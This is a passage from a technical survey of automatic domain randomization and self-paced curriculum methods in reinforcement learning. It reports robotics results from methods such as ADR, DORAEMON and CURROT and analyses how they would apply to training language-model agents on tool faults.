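The team rewrote ADR to run on thousands of simulated hands at once, with 40% testing boundaries at any moment and the rest doing ordinary training. The program kept the latest 256 scores for each boundary and cleared them only when the boundary moved, not after every check. This wastes less data, but it also lets the program check again after every new score, so a run of high scores by chance is more likely to trigger a widening. Averaging over 256 scores keeps that risk small.

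The separate step sizes let the team drop some of the formulas that OpenAI had used to convert its single step into physical units. The ranges also began at the team's best guesses instead of at zero width. The range for the cube's friction multiplier, for example, started at 0.3 to 0.9 and ended at 0.01 to 1.60. Each of the eight processors ran its own copy of ADR with its own ranges, partly to make training more likely to combine several extremes.

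The team tested one ADR policy and one policy trained with manually tuned ranges, with ten trials of each on three days. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes, and the manual-range policy averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's ten trials on a single setup, and here the engineers had tuned the manual ranges for the robot being tested. The team also noticed that the manual-range policy tended to get the cube stuck in positions from which the ADR policy could free it.

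The averages slightly overstate ADR's performance. The trials did not stop at 50, and one lucky run reached 112. On the day of that run, the ADR policy's median was 14, slightly below the other policy's 14.5. Counting every run above 50 as 50 lowers the ADR average over all 30 trials from 25.1 to 21.4, still well above the other policy's 12.2.

ADR also trained for longer, 60 hours against 34 for the manual ranges. This may not matter much, since the team reports that training with manual ranges leveled off after about 32 hours. A more serious problem is that the ADR policy trained on wider ranges, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the extra width. The team also observed, without formal tests, that the outcome can depend on which ranges happen to widen first, and that ADR may improve the policy on one parameter at the expense of another.

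### Grasping with a simple gripper

Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, used ADR on a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to pick up a flat box too wide to grasp from above, and it learned to push the box against a wall and tip it up. In 100 real trials per policy, the policy trained with ADR succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 33% for a policy trained without it.

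The second policy had trained in a single environment with no randomization, so the comparison measures the value of varied training in general and does not isolate the effect of the gate. The benefit was greatest on unfamiliar objects. Both policies lifted the standard box in nine trials out of ten, but only the ADR policy could lift a bottle (eight out of ten) or a plastic container (ten out of ten).

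A simulated experiment in the same paper provides more evidence about gradual widening. Zhou and Held varied where the gripper had to hold the box. Training began with one grasp, and the range of grasps grew whenever the policy succeeded more than 80% of the time at the edge of that range. These policies learned most of the grasps along one side of the box, while a policy that practiced the whole set from the beginning had trouble with every grasp. Like OpenAI's curriculum test, this result supports starting with a narrow range but doesn't show whether the widening had to depend on the policy's performance.

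### Simpler rules in 2026

More recent robot systems still tie difficulty to success but drop most of ADR's other mechanisms. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot with wheels on its legs to carry loose objects on its back without spilling them. The range of speeds the robot must follow widens as it succeeds, while the ranges for physical properties such as mass and friction stay fixed.

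Each simulated robot has its own range of speed commands for each direction of movement, starting from as little as 10% of the full range. After every episode, the program updates a running average of how well the robot followed its commands. For forward and sideways speed, it widens the range by a tenth of the full range if the average is above 80% of the maximum reward, and narrows it by the same amount if the average is below 50%. Just after a widening, the program draws 30% of its ordinary speed commands from the newly added edges and 70% from the range the robot had already mastered, so it runs no separate boundary tests.

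The running average gives half its weight to the latest episode, so it is about as noisy as an average of three independent scores, whereas OpenAI averaged 240. A simulated robot's range must often widen by luck, but each robot has its own range, so one mistaken widening affects only a tiny part of the training. Scoring ordinary episodes also takes less computation than running boundary tests, although a robot's range can widen partly because the robot did well on easy commands.

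On simulated slopes, the finished system kept its load in 91.1% of trials, compared with 61.5% for a version that estimated the robot's current state without predicting what would happen next. This comparison tests the effect of prediction, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary the widening rule in any comparison. Their tests on the physical robot were demonstrations without success counts.

In *LUCID*, Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026) went further and tied several kinds of difficulty to one number. Their system learns from videos of people what should happen to an object. A separate policy, trained in simulation, moves the robot hand to make it happen. Each of 20,480 simulated environments has a level from 0 to 10, which goes up after a success and down after a failure. The average level sets the difficulty for all of them. As the average rises, gravity increases from 1% to 100% of normal, random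 pushes on the object get stronger and the permitted error shrinks from 7 cm to 4 cm.

If the steps up and down are equal, the average level rises whenever more than half the attempts succeed, at least away from the two ends of the scale. This standard is much more lenient than the 80% in the fault-rate example above. A single number is also far easier to manage than dozens of separate boundaries. The drawback is that the designers must decide in advance how the difficulties should grow together, and if the policy struggles with the pushes, that also delays the changes to gravity and the permitted error.

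On three household tasks, the real robot succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a version that planned from a single generated video and never updated the plan. This comparison doesn't test the rule for raising difficulty. Neither do the paper's other experiments, which changed the network, the hand's controls, the training method and the cameras.

The policy trained with gradually rising difficulty never ran on the real robot. It had access to information that only a simulator can provide, so Gupta and colleagues used it as a teacher for a second policy that relied on cameras and other real sensors. The second policy trained at full difficulty from the start, partly by imitating the teacher and partly by trial and error. An easy start seems to matter most for an agent that has nothing to imitate and must find its first successes by chance.

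## Can the distribution of training conditions be learned instead?

Several methods learn how often to sample each condition, whereas ADR moves the ends of a range in fixed steps. These learned methods differ in which conditions they train on most. Active domain randomization favors conditions that change the agent's behavior, while LSDR favors those on which the agent already scores well. DORAEMON spreads training as broadly as a minimum success rate allows. It looks the most promising for tool faults because it doesn't need the conditions to have an order. Active domain randomization would probably go wrong even on a simple error message.

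### Searching for conditions that change behavior

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, first trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft softly. They varied only the strength of its main engine, from 8 to 20 (the default is 13), with weaker engines making the task harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than one trained evenly on all of it, so some conditions are more useful for training than others. But engineers rarely know in advance which ones, especially when they vary many parameters at once.

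Active domain randomization looks for them automatically, using the simulator's default settings as a reference environment:

1. Several small networks, the samplers, each propose a setting for the varied parameters.
2. The agent completes one rollout under each proposed setting and another in the reference environment.
3. A discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a rollout came from a varied environment, scores the first rollout.
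4. The sampler that proposed the setting receives a reward based on this score.
5. The agent trains on the varied rollouts alone, with the task's ordinary reward. The discriminator trains on both kinds.

The sampler's reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate. The reward is about −0.69 when the discriminator can only guess (D = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator is certain (D = 1). In practice, the program splits each rollout into single steps (state, action, next state) and averages the discriminator's outputs over them.

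The method depends on this reward fading. As the agent learns to cope with a weak engine, its flight should look more like a normal flight, so the discriminator should become less accurate and the samplers should move on to other conditions.

A single sampler might settle on one difficult setting and stay there. Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 10 or 15 samplers together with Stein variational policy gradient, which updates the weights φᵢ of sampler i as follows:

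φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/N) × Σⱼ [k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + α ∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ)]

Here N is the number of samplers, ε the step size, J(φⱼ) the expected reward of sampler j, and k a measure of how similar two samplers are. The first term moves each sampler in directions that raise the reward of samplers like it. The second term pushes similar samplers apart, with a strength set by α.

### From a lander to real robot arms

In the lander experiment, the samplers sampled engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 training steps, then mostly strong engines until about step 800,000. By then the agent could handle strong engines, and sampling shifted to weak ones. The finished agent came close to matching the one trained on the hand-picked range of 8 to 11, while an agent trained with uniform sampling still failed with weak engines. Each measurement averaged 25 trials, from five training runs with five random starts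 each.

The second task was to push a puck to a target with a simulated arm. Mehta and colleagues varied the puck's friction and damping between 67% and 100% of their defaults, then tested the agent between 50% and 67%, where the puck slides further. The puck could slide at all in only a quarter of the training range, and the samplers drew more often from the hardest part of that range. The resulting policy outperformed the one trained with uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. The uniform policy also lost some of its early skill as training continued.

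In the ErgoReacher task, an arm with four joints has to touch a target. Training varied eight parameters, too many for anyone to guess which combinations were hard. In the test, the motors were so weak that the arm could drop into positions it couldn't lift itself out of. Active domain randomization again scored better than uniform sampling, and its scores varied less between training runs.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the policies on real robot arms without further training. They varied the motor torque in the reaching task and the puck's friction in a pushing task. At each setting, they ran 125 trials per method, testing five policies on 25 goals each. That is far more trials than OpenAI ran with its robot hand, although the tasks are much simpler. Active domain randomization performed as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less.

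The million-step training limit favors active domain randomization because it counts only steps in the varied environments, not those in the reference rollouts. The method needs one reference rollout for every varied rollout, so it used roughly twice as much simulation as uniform sampling. The extra simulation matters little for a toy lander but would be expensive for a language-model agent.

The method also concentrates sampling within ranges fixed in advance and never widens them. When Mehta and colleagues first set the lander's engine strength to range from 6 to 20, the samplers focused on engines too weak for any landing, and the agent learned degenerate behavior. They noticed the lopsided sampling, found the cause and raised the lower limit. They present this as a benefit, since the samplers had exposed a badly chosen range before anyone tried a real robot. But it also means the method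 doesn't distinguish useful challenges from impossible ones.

### Measuring the cost of a condition directly

A policy can behave differently in a rollout without performing badly. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) describes a difference in behavior as a sign of only a "probable weakness" in the policy.

Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, replaced the discriminator with a measure of how much longer the agent takes in a varied environment. One copy of the agent moves around the reference environment and stops. Its final position becomes the goal for a second copy, which starts from the same place in a varied environment. If the first copy took t₁ steps and the second t₂, the samplers' reward is proportional to max(0, t₂ − t₁). The samplers therefore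 get no reward for a condition that doesn't slow the second copy, however different it looks.

On ErgoReacher, this version varied less across training runs than the original. It also avoided the unsolvable friction settings in a pushing task, which is a little surprising because the formula gives its largest reward when the second copy fails completely. The first copy is an older version of the second, which may keep the goals achievable, but this experiment varied only one parameter. On the real pushing robot, the original method still did best, although conditions differed between the two sets of trials.

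### Favoring what the agent can already do

Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, approached impossible conditions from the other side. Their method, LSDR, starts from a range that is deliberately too wide and learns which parts of it to avoid. Let p be the wide starting distribution, q the learned one, and J(z) the agent's score under condition z. LSDR looks for the q that maximizes

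average over p of [J(z) × log q(z)] − α × KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p, so the second term keeps q from shrinking to a few easy conditions. A little algebra shows what the formula does. Apart from a constant, −KL(p‖q) is the average over p of log q(z), so the two terms combine into the average of (J(z) + α) × log q(z). If J(z) + α is always positive and q can take any shape, the best choice is

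q(z) proportional to p(z) × (J(z) + α)

Suppose p gives equal weight to clean rollouts, where an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and high-fault rollouts, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With α = 0.1, the weights are 1.0 and 0.2, so 83% of training rollouts would be clean. With α = 1, 63% would be. LSDR therefore trains more on the easier condition, whereas active domain randomization would favor the harder one.

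On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, LSDR started with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2, roughly 70% of which are physically impossible or prevent hopping. It settled on about 0.0015 to 0.09, close to the range in which separately trained agents could hop. Seven repetitions gave nearly the same result. But the learned range for friction, −3 to 3, still included impossible negative values.

Mozifian and colleagues recognized the bias toward easy conditions. When they trained the policy only on the worst 10 of every 100 rollouts, the learned range of torso sizes widened to about 0 to 0.14. Their policies also received the true parameter values as input, whereas a tool-using agent is not told in advance which calls will fail.

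### As broad as success allows

Tiboni and colleagues turned the balance between breadth and success into a constraint. Their method is DORAEMON, short for Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization. It solves

maximize H(ν), subject to P(success) ≥ α

where ν is the distribution of training conditions, H(ν) its entropy, and P(success) the agent's success rate on conditions drawn from ν. The floor α was 0.5 in their experiments. Each update must also keep KL(ν_new‖ν_old) below a limit ε, so that the distribution changes gradually.

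To determine how far it can broaden ν, the program reweights rollouts it already has to estimate the success rate under a distribution it hasn't used yet. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of clean rollouts and in 40% of those with a rate limit, and 20% of training rollouts include a rate limit. Its overall success rate is 80%. To test a share of 40%, the program counts each rate-limited rollout twice (0.4 ÷ 0.2) and each clean one 0.75 times (0.6 ÷ 0.8), which gives an estimate of 70%. If the floor is 0.7, the share can rise to 40% but no further. The limit ε would probably spread this change over several updates.

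ADR adjusts the training distribution using separate boundary tests, each of which informs at most one boundary. DORAEMON uses every rollout, adjusts all the parameters together and bases the size of each change on the data. If the success rate drops below the required minimum, a backup step looks for the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success.

The example also shows that the conditions don't need to be ordered. ADR can't step from a rate limit to a stale price, because neither comes after the other, but DORAEMON can give each kind of fault a share of the rollouts. Tiboni and colleagues mention object shapes as a possible set of discrete conditions, though they tested only continuous parameters. Each kind of fault would need a small share from the start, because the program can only reweight rollouts it already has.

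Applying the floor to the average success rate is a serious weakness for tool faults. If half the rollouts contain a fault, an agent that succeeds in every clean rollout and fails in every faulty one still meets a floor of 0.5. An even split is the broadest possible distribution over two conditions, so DORAEMON would reach maximum breadth even though the agent had learned nothing about faults. A separate floor for each fault type would prevent this. ADR's boundary tests are stricter because they measure the agent's performance at the edge of the training range.

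DORAEMON outperformed ADR in all six simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method. Tiboni and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push a box with an unknown center of mass to within 3 cm of a target. They varied 17 parameters and tested ten policies per method, with three real-world trials for each policy.

| Training conditions | Success in simulation | Successes in 30 real trials |
|---|---|---|
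| No variation | 15.1% | 4 |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0 |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 14 |
| ADR | 30.5% | 8 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 |

DORAEMON's lead over ADR on the real robot is probably not due to chance, but its lead over LSDR could be. Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's result to the slow growth of its training distribution. With 17 parameters, ADR has 34 boundaries to test one at a time, and OpenAI trained with it for months. The comparison therefore shows that DORAEMON makes better use of a limited training budget, but not which method would do better with a very large one.

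Of the floors 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the lowest gave the best results on Hopper over the full range of conditions, probably because it allowed broader training. But the box-pushing policy performed best before the distribution reached its greatest breadth, and then got worse. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used DORAEMON with a 50% floor to train a laser controller. This reduced manual tuning, but the controller performed only about as well as one trained on uniform ranges tuned by hand.

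Tiboni and colleagues also found that the backup step doesn't always restore lost skills. It returns the agent to easier conditions, but by then the policy may have forgotten how to handle some of the others. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *HORIZON* by restoring the policy as well. Their program widens one group of physical conditions at a time for a four-legged robot, then tests the policy on both the new conditions and those already mastered. If the policy fails either test, the program reloads the last successful version and tries a smaller step.

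The second test seems to be informative. In records of 1,509 training phases, the range later grew after 86% of the phases that passed both tests, compared with 56% of those in which the robot coped with the new conditions but had become worse on the old ones. Bai and colleagues also report a score for a rival method labelled "ADR". They cite active domain randomization for it but describe it as widening the distribution, as automatic domain randomization does, so the score is hard to attribute to either method.

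### Conditions that depend on each other

ADR and the main version of DORAEMON draw each parameter independently, but tool faults are often correlated. If two tools each fail in 10% of rollouts, independent sampling makes both fail together in only 1%, but if they run on the same server, the true figure could be close to 10%. Some combinations of faults may also be impossible to handle even if each fault alone is manageable. For example, an agent can use a backup search tool when the main one is down, but it can't search when both are down.

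Vuong and colleagues suggested in 2019 that generative neural networks could represent such dependencies. GoFlow, the method in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, does this with a normalizing flow. The flow draws random numbers from a simple distribution and passes them through a series of reversible transformations, whose settings training adjusts. Because each transformation is reversible, the program can calculate the exact probability density of any combination of parameters. GoFlow looks for the distribution p and policy π that maximize

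average reward + α × H(p) − β × KL(p_old‖p)

The three terms favor success, breadth and gradual change. Unlike DORAEMON, GoFlow adds them together, so enough extra breadth can compensate for a lower success rate.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of a wide range of conditions in which the policy reached a required score. On a four-legged robot, GoFlow reached 27.5%, compared with 7.0% for ADR and 8.6% for training without variation. It had the highest average coverage in all six simulated tasks, though several of the leads were small compared with the variation between runs. The ranges were deliberately far too wide, and in some tasks even their midpoints were infeasible. That puts ADR at a disadvantage, because it has to start from conditions in which the agent can succeed. OpenAI started it from values measured on the real robot.

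Despite its higher coverage, GoFlow had a worse average over the lowest tenth of scores than plain uniform sampling on three of the six tasks, including the four-legged robot. A method that concentrates on solvable conditions can neglect the rest. In a real gear-insertion task, GoFlow succeeded in 9 trials out of 10, uniform sampling in 6, and ADR, LSDR and DORAEMON in 5 each. If GoFlow were no better than ADR, it would still lead ADR by at least this much in about one in 14 such comparisons.

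GoFlow learns which combinations of parameters the agent can solve, not which ones occur in practice. For given ranges, entropy is highest when the parameters are independent, so GoFlow introduces a dependency only if it helps the agent succeed. Nothing in its objective would make two tools fail together in training because they share a server. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that designers specify such dependencies explicitly, and gives the example of a material's friction and appearance. For tool faults, designers could take the dependencies from records of past outages.

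### When the difference is an error message

None of these experiments involved tool faults. But the way active domain randomization computes its reward suggests what would happen if tools worked in the reference environment and were faulty in the varied one.

Suppose an agent has fully mastered rate limits. On the water-bottle errand, it receives status code 429 once, waits, tries again and completes the order in five calls instead of four. No clean rollout contains that code, so the discriminator can identify the failed step with certainty and output 1. If it can only guess on the other four steps, outputting 0.5 for each, its average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a clean rollout. If every call fails once before it succeeds, the average is 0.75. The samplers could therefore keep increasing their reward by raising the fault rate, even though the agent had nothing left to learn.

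The problem is worse for a language model because the error message stays in its context. If the discriminator receives the whole context at each step, it can recognize every step after the first error. An error on the first call would then produce a larger reward than the same error on the last call, regardless of which was harder to handle.

Silent faults have the opposite problem. If the agent accepts a stale price and continues as usual, the rollout looks clean, and the samplers get little reward for finding a real weakness, though a discriminator that had memorized the correct prices could still detect the fault. If the agent later learns to notice and correct the price, its behavior differs from a clean rollout and the reward rises. Training would therefore drift toward faults the agent notices and away from those it misses.

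This problem also occurs in robotics, in a milder form. A weak engine produces less thrust for the same command, so a good enough discriminator could recognize it even during a perfect landing. In the lander experiment, the reward evidently fell enough for the samplers to shift to other settings. A discriminator can recognize an error code much more easily than a slight loss of thrust.

Hiding tool results from the discriminator wouldn't solve this, because waiting and retrying are also visible differences. The variant from Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, which has no reference environment, might work better. Its discriminator compares rollouts of the same task from before and after the agent adapts to it. With tool faults, both sets would contain the error message, so the discriminator could no longer use it to tell them apart. But the reward would then measure how much the agent's behavior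 had changed, even if it had changed for the worse.

Training could instead reward the samplers for the drop in success that a fault causes. This drop disappears once the agent can handle a rate limit, and it is large when a stale price leads to a wrong outcome. However, a permanent outage would keep the drop at its maximum, so the samplers would favor such outages, much as the lander's samplers favored the weakest engines.

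Rewarding mixed results would avoid both problems. One such reward is p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate under a given fault. It is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest when the agent succeeds half the time. GRPO already runs the groups of rollouts needed to estimate p, and learns only from groups with mixed results. The reward would also be zero for a solvable fault that the agent had never handled, so training would need to start with an easier version of that fault.

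## How does self-paced reinforcement learning move toward a target distribution?

Self-paced reinforcement learning starts with a target distribution, the mix of conditions the agent is meant to handle. Early in training, it favors conditions in which the agent already scores well. As the agent improves, it shifts the training mix toward the target and stops once the two match. ADR has no target distribution and keeps widening its ranges as long as the agent performs well, even if the wider ranges include conditions the agent will never meet.

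Pascal Klink and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, have developed the method since 2019. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Belousov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first version, assumes that the designers know the target distribution. That is often reasonable in robotics, where someone usually knows which tasks the robot is for.

### Reward minus divergence

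Let c be a condition, such as a level of tool fault. Let p(c) be its share of the training rollouts, μ(c) its share in the target and J(c) the agent's expected reward under it. After each round of training, the program looks for the p that maximizes

average of J(c) over p − α × KL(p‖μ), subject to KL(p‖p_old) ≤ ε

The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For each condition, take the logarithm of its share under p divided by its share under μ, then average these logarithms over conditions drawn from p:

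KL(p‖μ) = Σ p(c) × log[p(c) ÷ μ(c)]

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows as p concentrates on conditions that are rare under μ, and it is infinite if p includes a condition that has zero probability under μ. Swapping p and μ generally changes the value, so it isn't a true distance.

The weight α sets how strongly the program penalizes departures from the target. When α is zero, the program moves toward the easiest conditions, and when α is very high, it moves toward the target regardless of the agent's performance. Without the step limit ε, the best mix would be proportional to μ(c) × exp(J(c)/α), which multiplies each condition's target share by a factor that grows with the agent's success in that condition.

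Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept α at zero for a set number of rounds, so that training could settle on tasks the agent could manage. After that they used

α = ζ × (average reward) ÷ KL(p_old‖μ)

which makes the penalty a constant proportion ζ of the reward. An agent that scores better is pulled harder toward the target, and the pull also strengthens as the remaining divergence shrinks. The step limit keeps this from getting out of hand. It also guards against bad estimates, since the program knows little about the agent's performance in conditions it has rarely sampled.

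### Gates, cups and balls

In the standard test, a point must pass through a gate in a wall to reach a goal. The target task has a narrow gate off to one side and a frictionless floor. Agents that train only on this task tend to learn to move up to the wall and stay there, because that brings them closer to the goal. Self-paced training began with wide gates, then narrowed them and moved them to the target position.

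*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) reports average final reward over 20 runs. With proximal policy optimization, self-paced training scored 8.45, compared with 2.40 for training on the target alone and 0.67 for training on random tasks. ALP-GMM, a method that favors tasks on which performance is changing fastest, scored 2.43. It doesn't use the target distribution, so it spent much of its training on gates that were irrelevant to it. The advantage depended on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, and with friction held fixed, self-paced training scored 5.67 and random tasks 4.99, a gap smaller than either standard error.

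Knowing the target also helped less when the target was broad. A simulated robot arm had to catch balls thrown to many positions and was rewarded only when it caught one. Self-paced training scored 53.9, ALP-GMM 46.5 and training on the target alone 22.1. Klink and colleagues describe the results of the different curricula as similar.

The ball-in-a-cup task looks most like the problem of tool faults, because the agent earns nothing unless the whole attempt succeeds. Training started with oversized cups and shrank them toward the real size. The self-paced policies beat all the alternatives, and the learned movements worked on a real robot arm after some fine-tuning. But each update used only 16 attempts and learning sometimes failed, so the published curves cover the best 10 of 20 runs.

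### A floor instead of a price

Choosing ζ and the number of opening rounds takes some care. If ζ is too small, training lingers on easy tasks, and if it is too large, the mix moves on before the agent is ready. In 2021 Klink and colleagues replaced both settings with V, the lowest average performance they would accept:

minimize KL(p‖μ), subject to (average of J(c) over p) ≥ V and KL(p‖p_old) ≤ ε

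The program now gets as close to the target distribution as the agent's performance permits. It concentrates on easier conditions until the agent first reaches the performance threshold V. If performance later drops below V, the mix of conditions stays the same until performance recovers.

The final rewards of the two versions did not differ significantly across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, but the version with the floor usually learned faster. It took 59 rounds instead of 134 to reach a set score in one case, though 220 instead of 198 in another. DORAEMON's objective is the special case in which the target is uniform, since minimizing the divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as maximizing entropy.

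### Three fault levels

Suppose designers expect 20% of tool faults to be mild, 30% medium and 50% severe. The agent currently succeeds 90%, 70% and 30% of the time at these levels, and the floor V on its average success rate is 70%. It would average only 54% on the target mix, so training can't start with that mix.

Leaving the step limit aside, the best mix is proportional to μ(c) × exp(ηJ(c)), where η plays the part of 1/α. The program raises η from zero until the average reaches 0.7, which happens near η = 2.7:

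- Mild: 0.2 × exp(2.7 × 0.9) = 2.27
- Medium: 0.3 × exp(2.7 × 0.7) = 1.99
- Severe: 0.5 × exp(2.7 × 0.3) = 1.12

Dividing each by their sum, 5.38, gives shares of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. As the agent improves, less tilting is necessary.

| Success rates (mild, medium, severe) | η | Training shares | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.42, 0.37, 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.30, 0.38, 0.32 | 0.70 |
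| 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 | 0 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the agent exceeds the floor on the target distribution, so the mix stops changing. Training can continue, but it will never include anything harder, even though the agent still fails 40% of rollouts with severe faults.

### Why a share of zero is permanent

If training starts with only mild faults, in shares of 1, 0 and 0, a KL step limit prevents it from ever reaching the other two levels. Giving severe faults a share of 0.01 in the next mix would add the term 0.01 × log(0.01 ÷ 0) to KL(p‖p_old), making the divergence infinite and so larger than any ε. ADR, by contrast, can start from a range of zero width because it measures its steps along the range.

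The remedy, as with DORAEMON, is to give every level a small share from the beginning. With ε = 0.05, a single update could raise a share from 0.1% to about 2.3%. But at a share of 0.1%, about nine in ten batches of 100 rollouts would contain no severe fault, and so would provide no evidence of how the agent copes with one. A starting share of a few percent would be more practical. The early experiments didn't have this problem because they used Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which give every value some probability.

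*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a method that resembles ADR but has a set endpoint. It trains an agent against the worst disturbances within a budget, which grows toward a maximum that the designers choose. The method runs into the same problem of an infinite KL divergence, because the current budget and the maximum are two different single values, so it uses their squared difference instead. Each update pulls the budget toward the maximum and subtracts an estimate of how much reward the agent would lose by becoming more robust. By this formula, the budget stops growing when the two balance, which can happen below the maximum. Satheesh and colleagues report returns under disturbance that were 24.1% higher on average than those of fixed or simpler schedules.

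### When the average skips the middle

The floor on average performance can hide failures on severe faults, but a worse flaw is that it can be met by training mostly on faults the agent always or never handles. Suppose the agent always handles mild faults, handles medium ones half the time and never handles severe ones. If the target shares are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and the floor is 0.5, tilting the target to meet the floor gives about 45% mild, 11% medium and 45% severe. The successes on mild faults offset the failures on severe ones, so the average is exactly 0.5. With GRPO, which learns only from groups with mixed results, roughly nine tenths of the rollouts would teach the agent nothing.

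Klink, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport*, identified this splitting in their earlier method. Using Gaussian distributions had partly hidden it, since a single Gaussian can't put weight on two extremes and skip the middle. A distribution over kinds of tool fault, which are separate categories, wouldn't have that constraint, so the splitting would show in full.

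Their fix, CURROT, makes two changes. It requires every training condition to meet the performance floor individually, not just on average. It also measures closeness to the target with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. In the example, severe faults fail the floor, so CURROT moves their 90% to the nearest level that passes. The mix becomes 5% mild and 95% medium, the level where the agent has the most to learn. A limit on the Wasserstein distance between successive mixes spreads this change over several updates, and a level with a share of zero can now gain one.

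If the agent never meets the performance floor on severe faults, though, CURROT will never train it on them. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, describes lowering the floor over time, so training would eventually include these faults.

The repair also requires a distance between conditions, and the choice of distance can decide whether training works. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a maze where the agent had to reach goals on the far side of a long wall. CURROT's average return was 0.62 when the distance between two goals was the shortest walking path, but zero with straight-line distance, which treats goals on opposite sides of the wall as neighbors. The return was also zero when the distance was the difference in the reward an ideal agent would earn,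 although forcing some variety into the training mix raised it to as much as 0.45. For tool faults, this third result is a reason not to use success rates as the distance, since two different faults, such as a rate limit and a stale price, might be equally hard.

People can design a suitable distance by hand even when the conditions are discrete. In another test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box, with 81,920 possible starting arrangements. With a hand-designed distance that accounted for the key and the door, all 20 CURROT runs produced a good policy. Training on the target alone succeeded in only some runs.

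The rival method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) is closer to ADR. It plans a path from an easy distribution to the target in advance, takes one step along it whenever average performance passes a threshold, and never moves back to an easier distribution. It matched CURROT on the locked-door task but did clearly worse when some target tasks were impossible, such as goals inside walls, because its fixed path led it to train on more and more of them. CURROT did better by keeping a looser standard of success for those goals, though an agent trained only on the reachable goals did better still. A permanent outage would pose the same difficulty in training with tool faults.

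When teaching a two-legged walker to cross obstacles, the earlier self-paced method had often scored worse than training on random tasks. CURROT did at least as well as the best of the other methods, both when most obstacle courses were impossible and when most were trivial.

### A cheaper version in 2026

*Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) introduces SPGL, which returns to Gaussian distributions and the minimum on average performance. It calculates each new training mix from a formula, whereas the 2020 version runs a numerical search that can be slow and unstable. SPGL also reverses the KL divergence to KL(μ‖p), which penalizes a training mix for leaving out parts of the target.

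| Success rate on the target | Target only | 2020 method | SPGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point and gate, conditions hidden | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Lunar lander, conditions hidden | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Ball catching | 7% | 21% | 31% |

These tests are a closer match for tool faults because the agent could not see the settings that varied, such as the wind around the lander. SPGL's improvement in ball catching is substantial. On the lunar lander, its lead in reward over the 2020 method could easily be chance (p = 0.373 in Sahraei Ardakani and Song's own test), although they describe it as significant. The lander results also suggest that a curriculum adds little when the agent can already learn from the target directly.

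### Naming the target for tool faults

To use any of these methods for tool faults, designers need to estimate the faults that the agent will meet in deployment. Logs from working agents are the obvious source, but they record timeouts and rate limits much better than silent faults such as stale prices, which look like any other result. Public bug reports, such as those that Iannillo and colleagues mined, are biased toward lasting failures.

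An accurate estimate of how often tools fail may also make a poor target. If 1% of tool calls fail, only about 4% of rollouts on the four-call water-bottle errand contain a fault. An agent that succeeds in 90% of clean rollouts and 10% of faulty ones would average about 0.87, well above a floor of 0.7. The program would then move straight to the target, where the agent would rarely practice on faults. Designers would probably have to make faults more common in the target than they are in reality, though this could teach the agent to expect failures that rarely happen. They would still have to do this if they set a separate floor for faulty rollouts, because that floor would only delay the move to a target in which faults are rare.

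ADR doesn't need an estimate of the target distribution, which helps when the tools are new or their failures change from month to month. However, it may use many rollouts on fault rates that no working service would reach.

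## How do engineers escalate faults in live systems?

Engineers who run large online services also inject faults on purpose, but into software that customers are using. In this practice, called chaos engineering, they start with a small share of users, compare them with a control group and stop if the service suffers. After a pass, they expose more users or try a harsher fault. Like ADR, chaos engineering escalates after a pass and backs off after a failure. But after a failed experiment, a person repairs the software, whereas ADR leaves the agent to improve through further training.

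### An expectation to disprove

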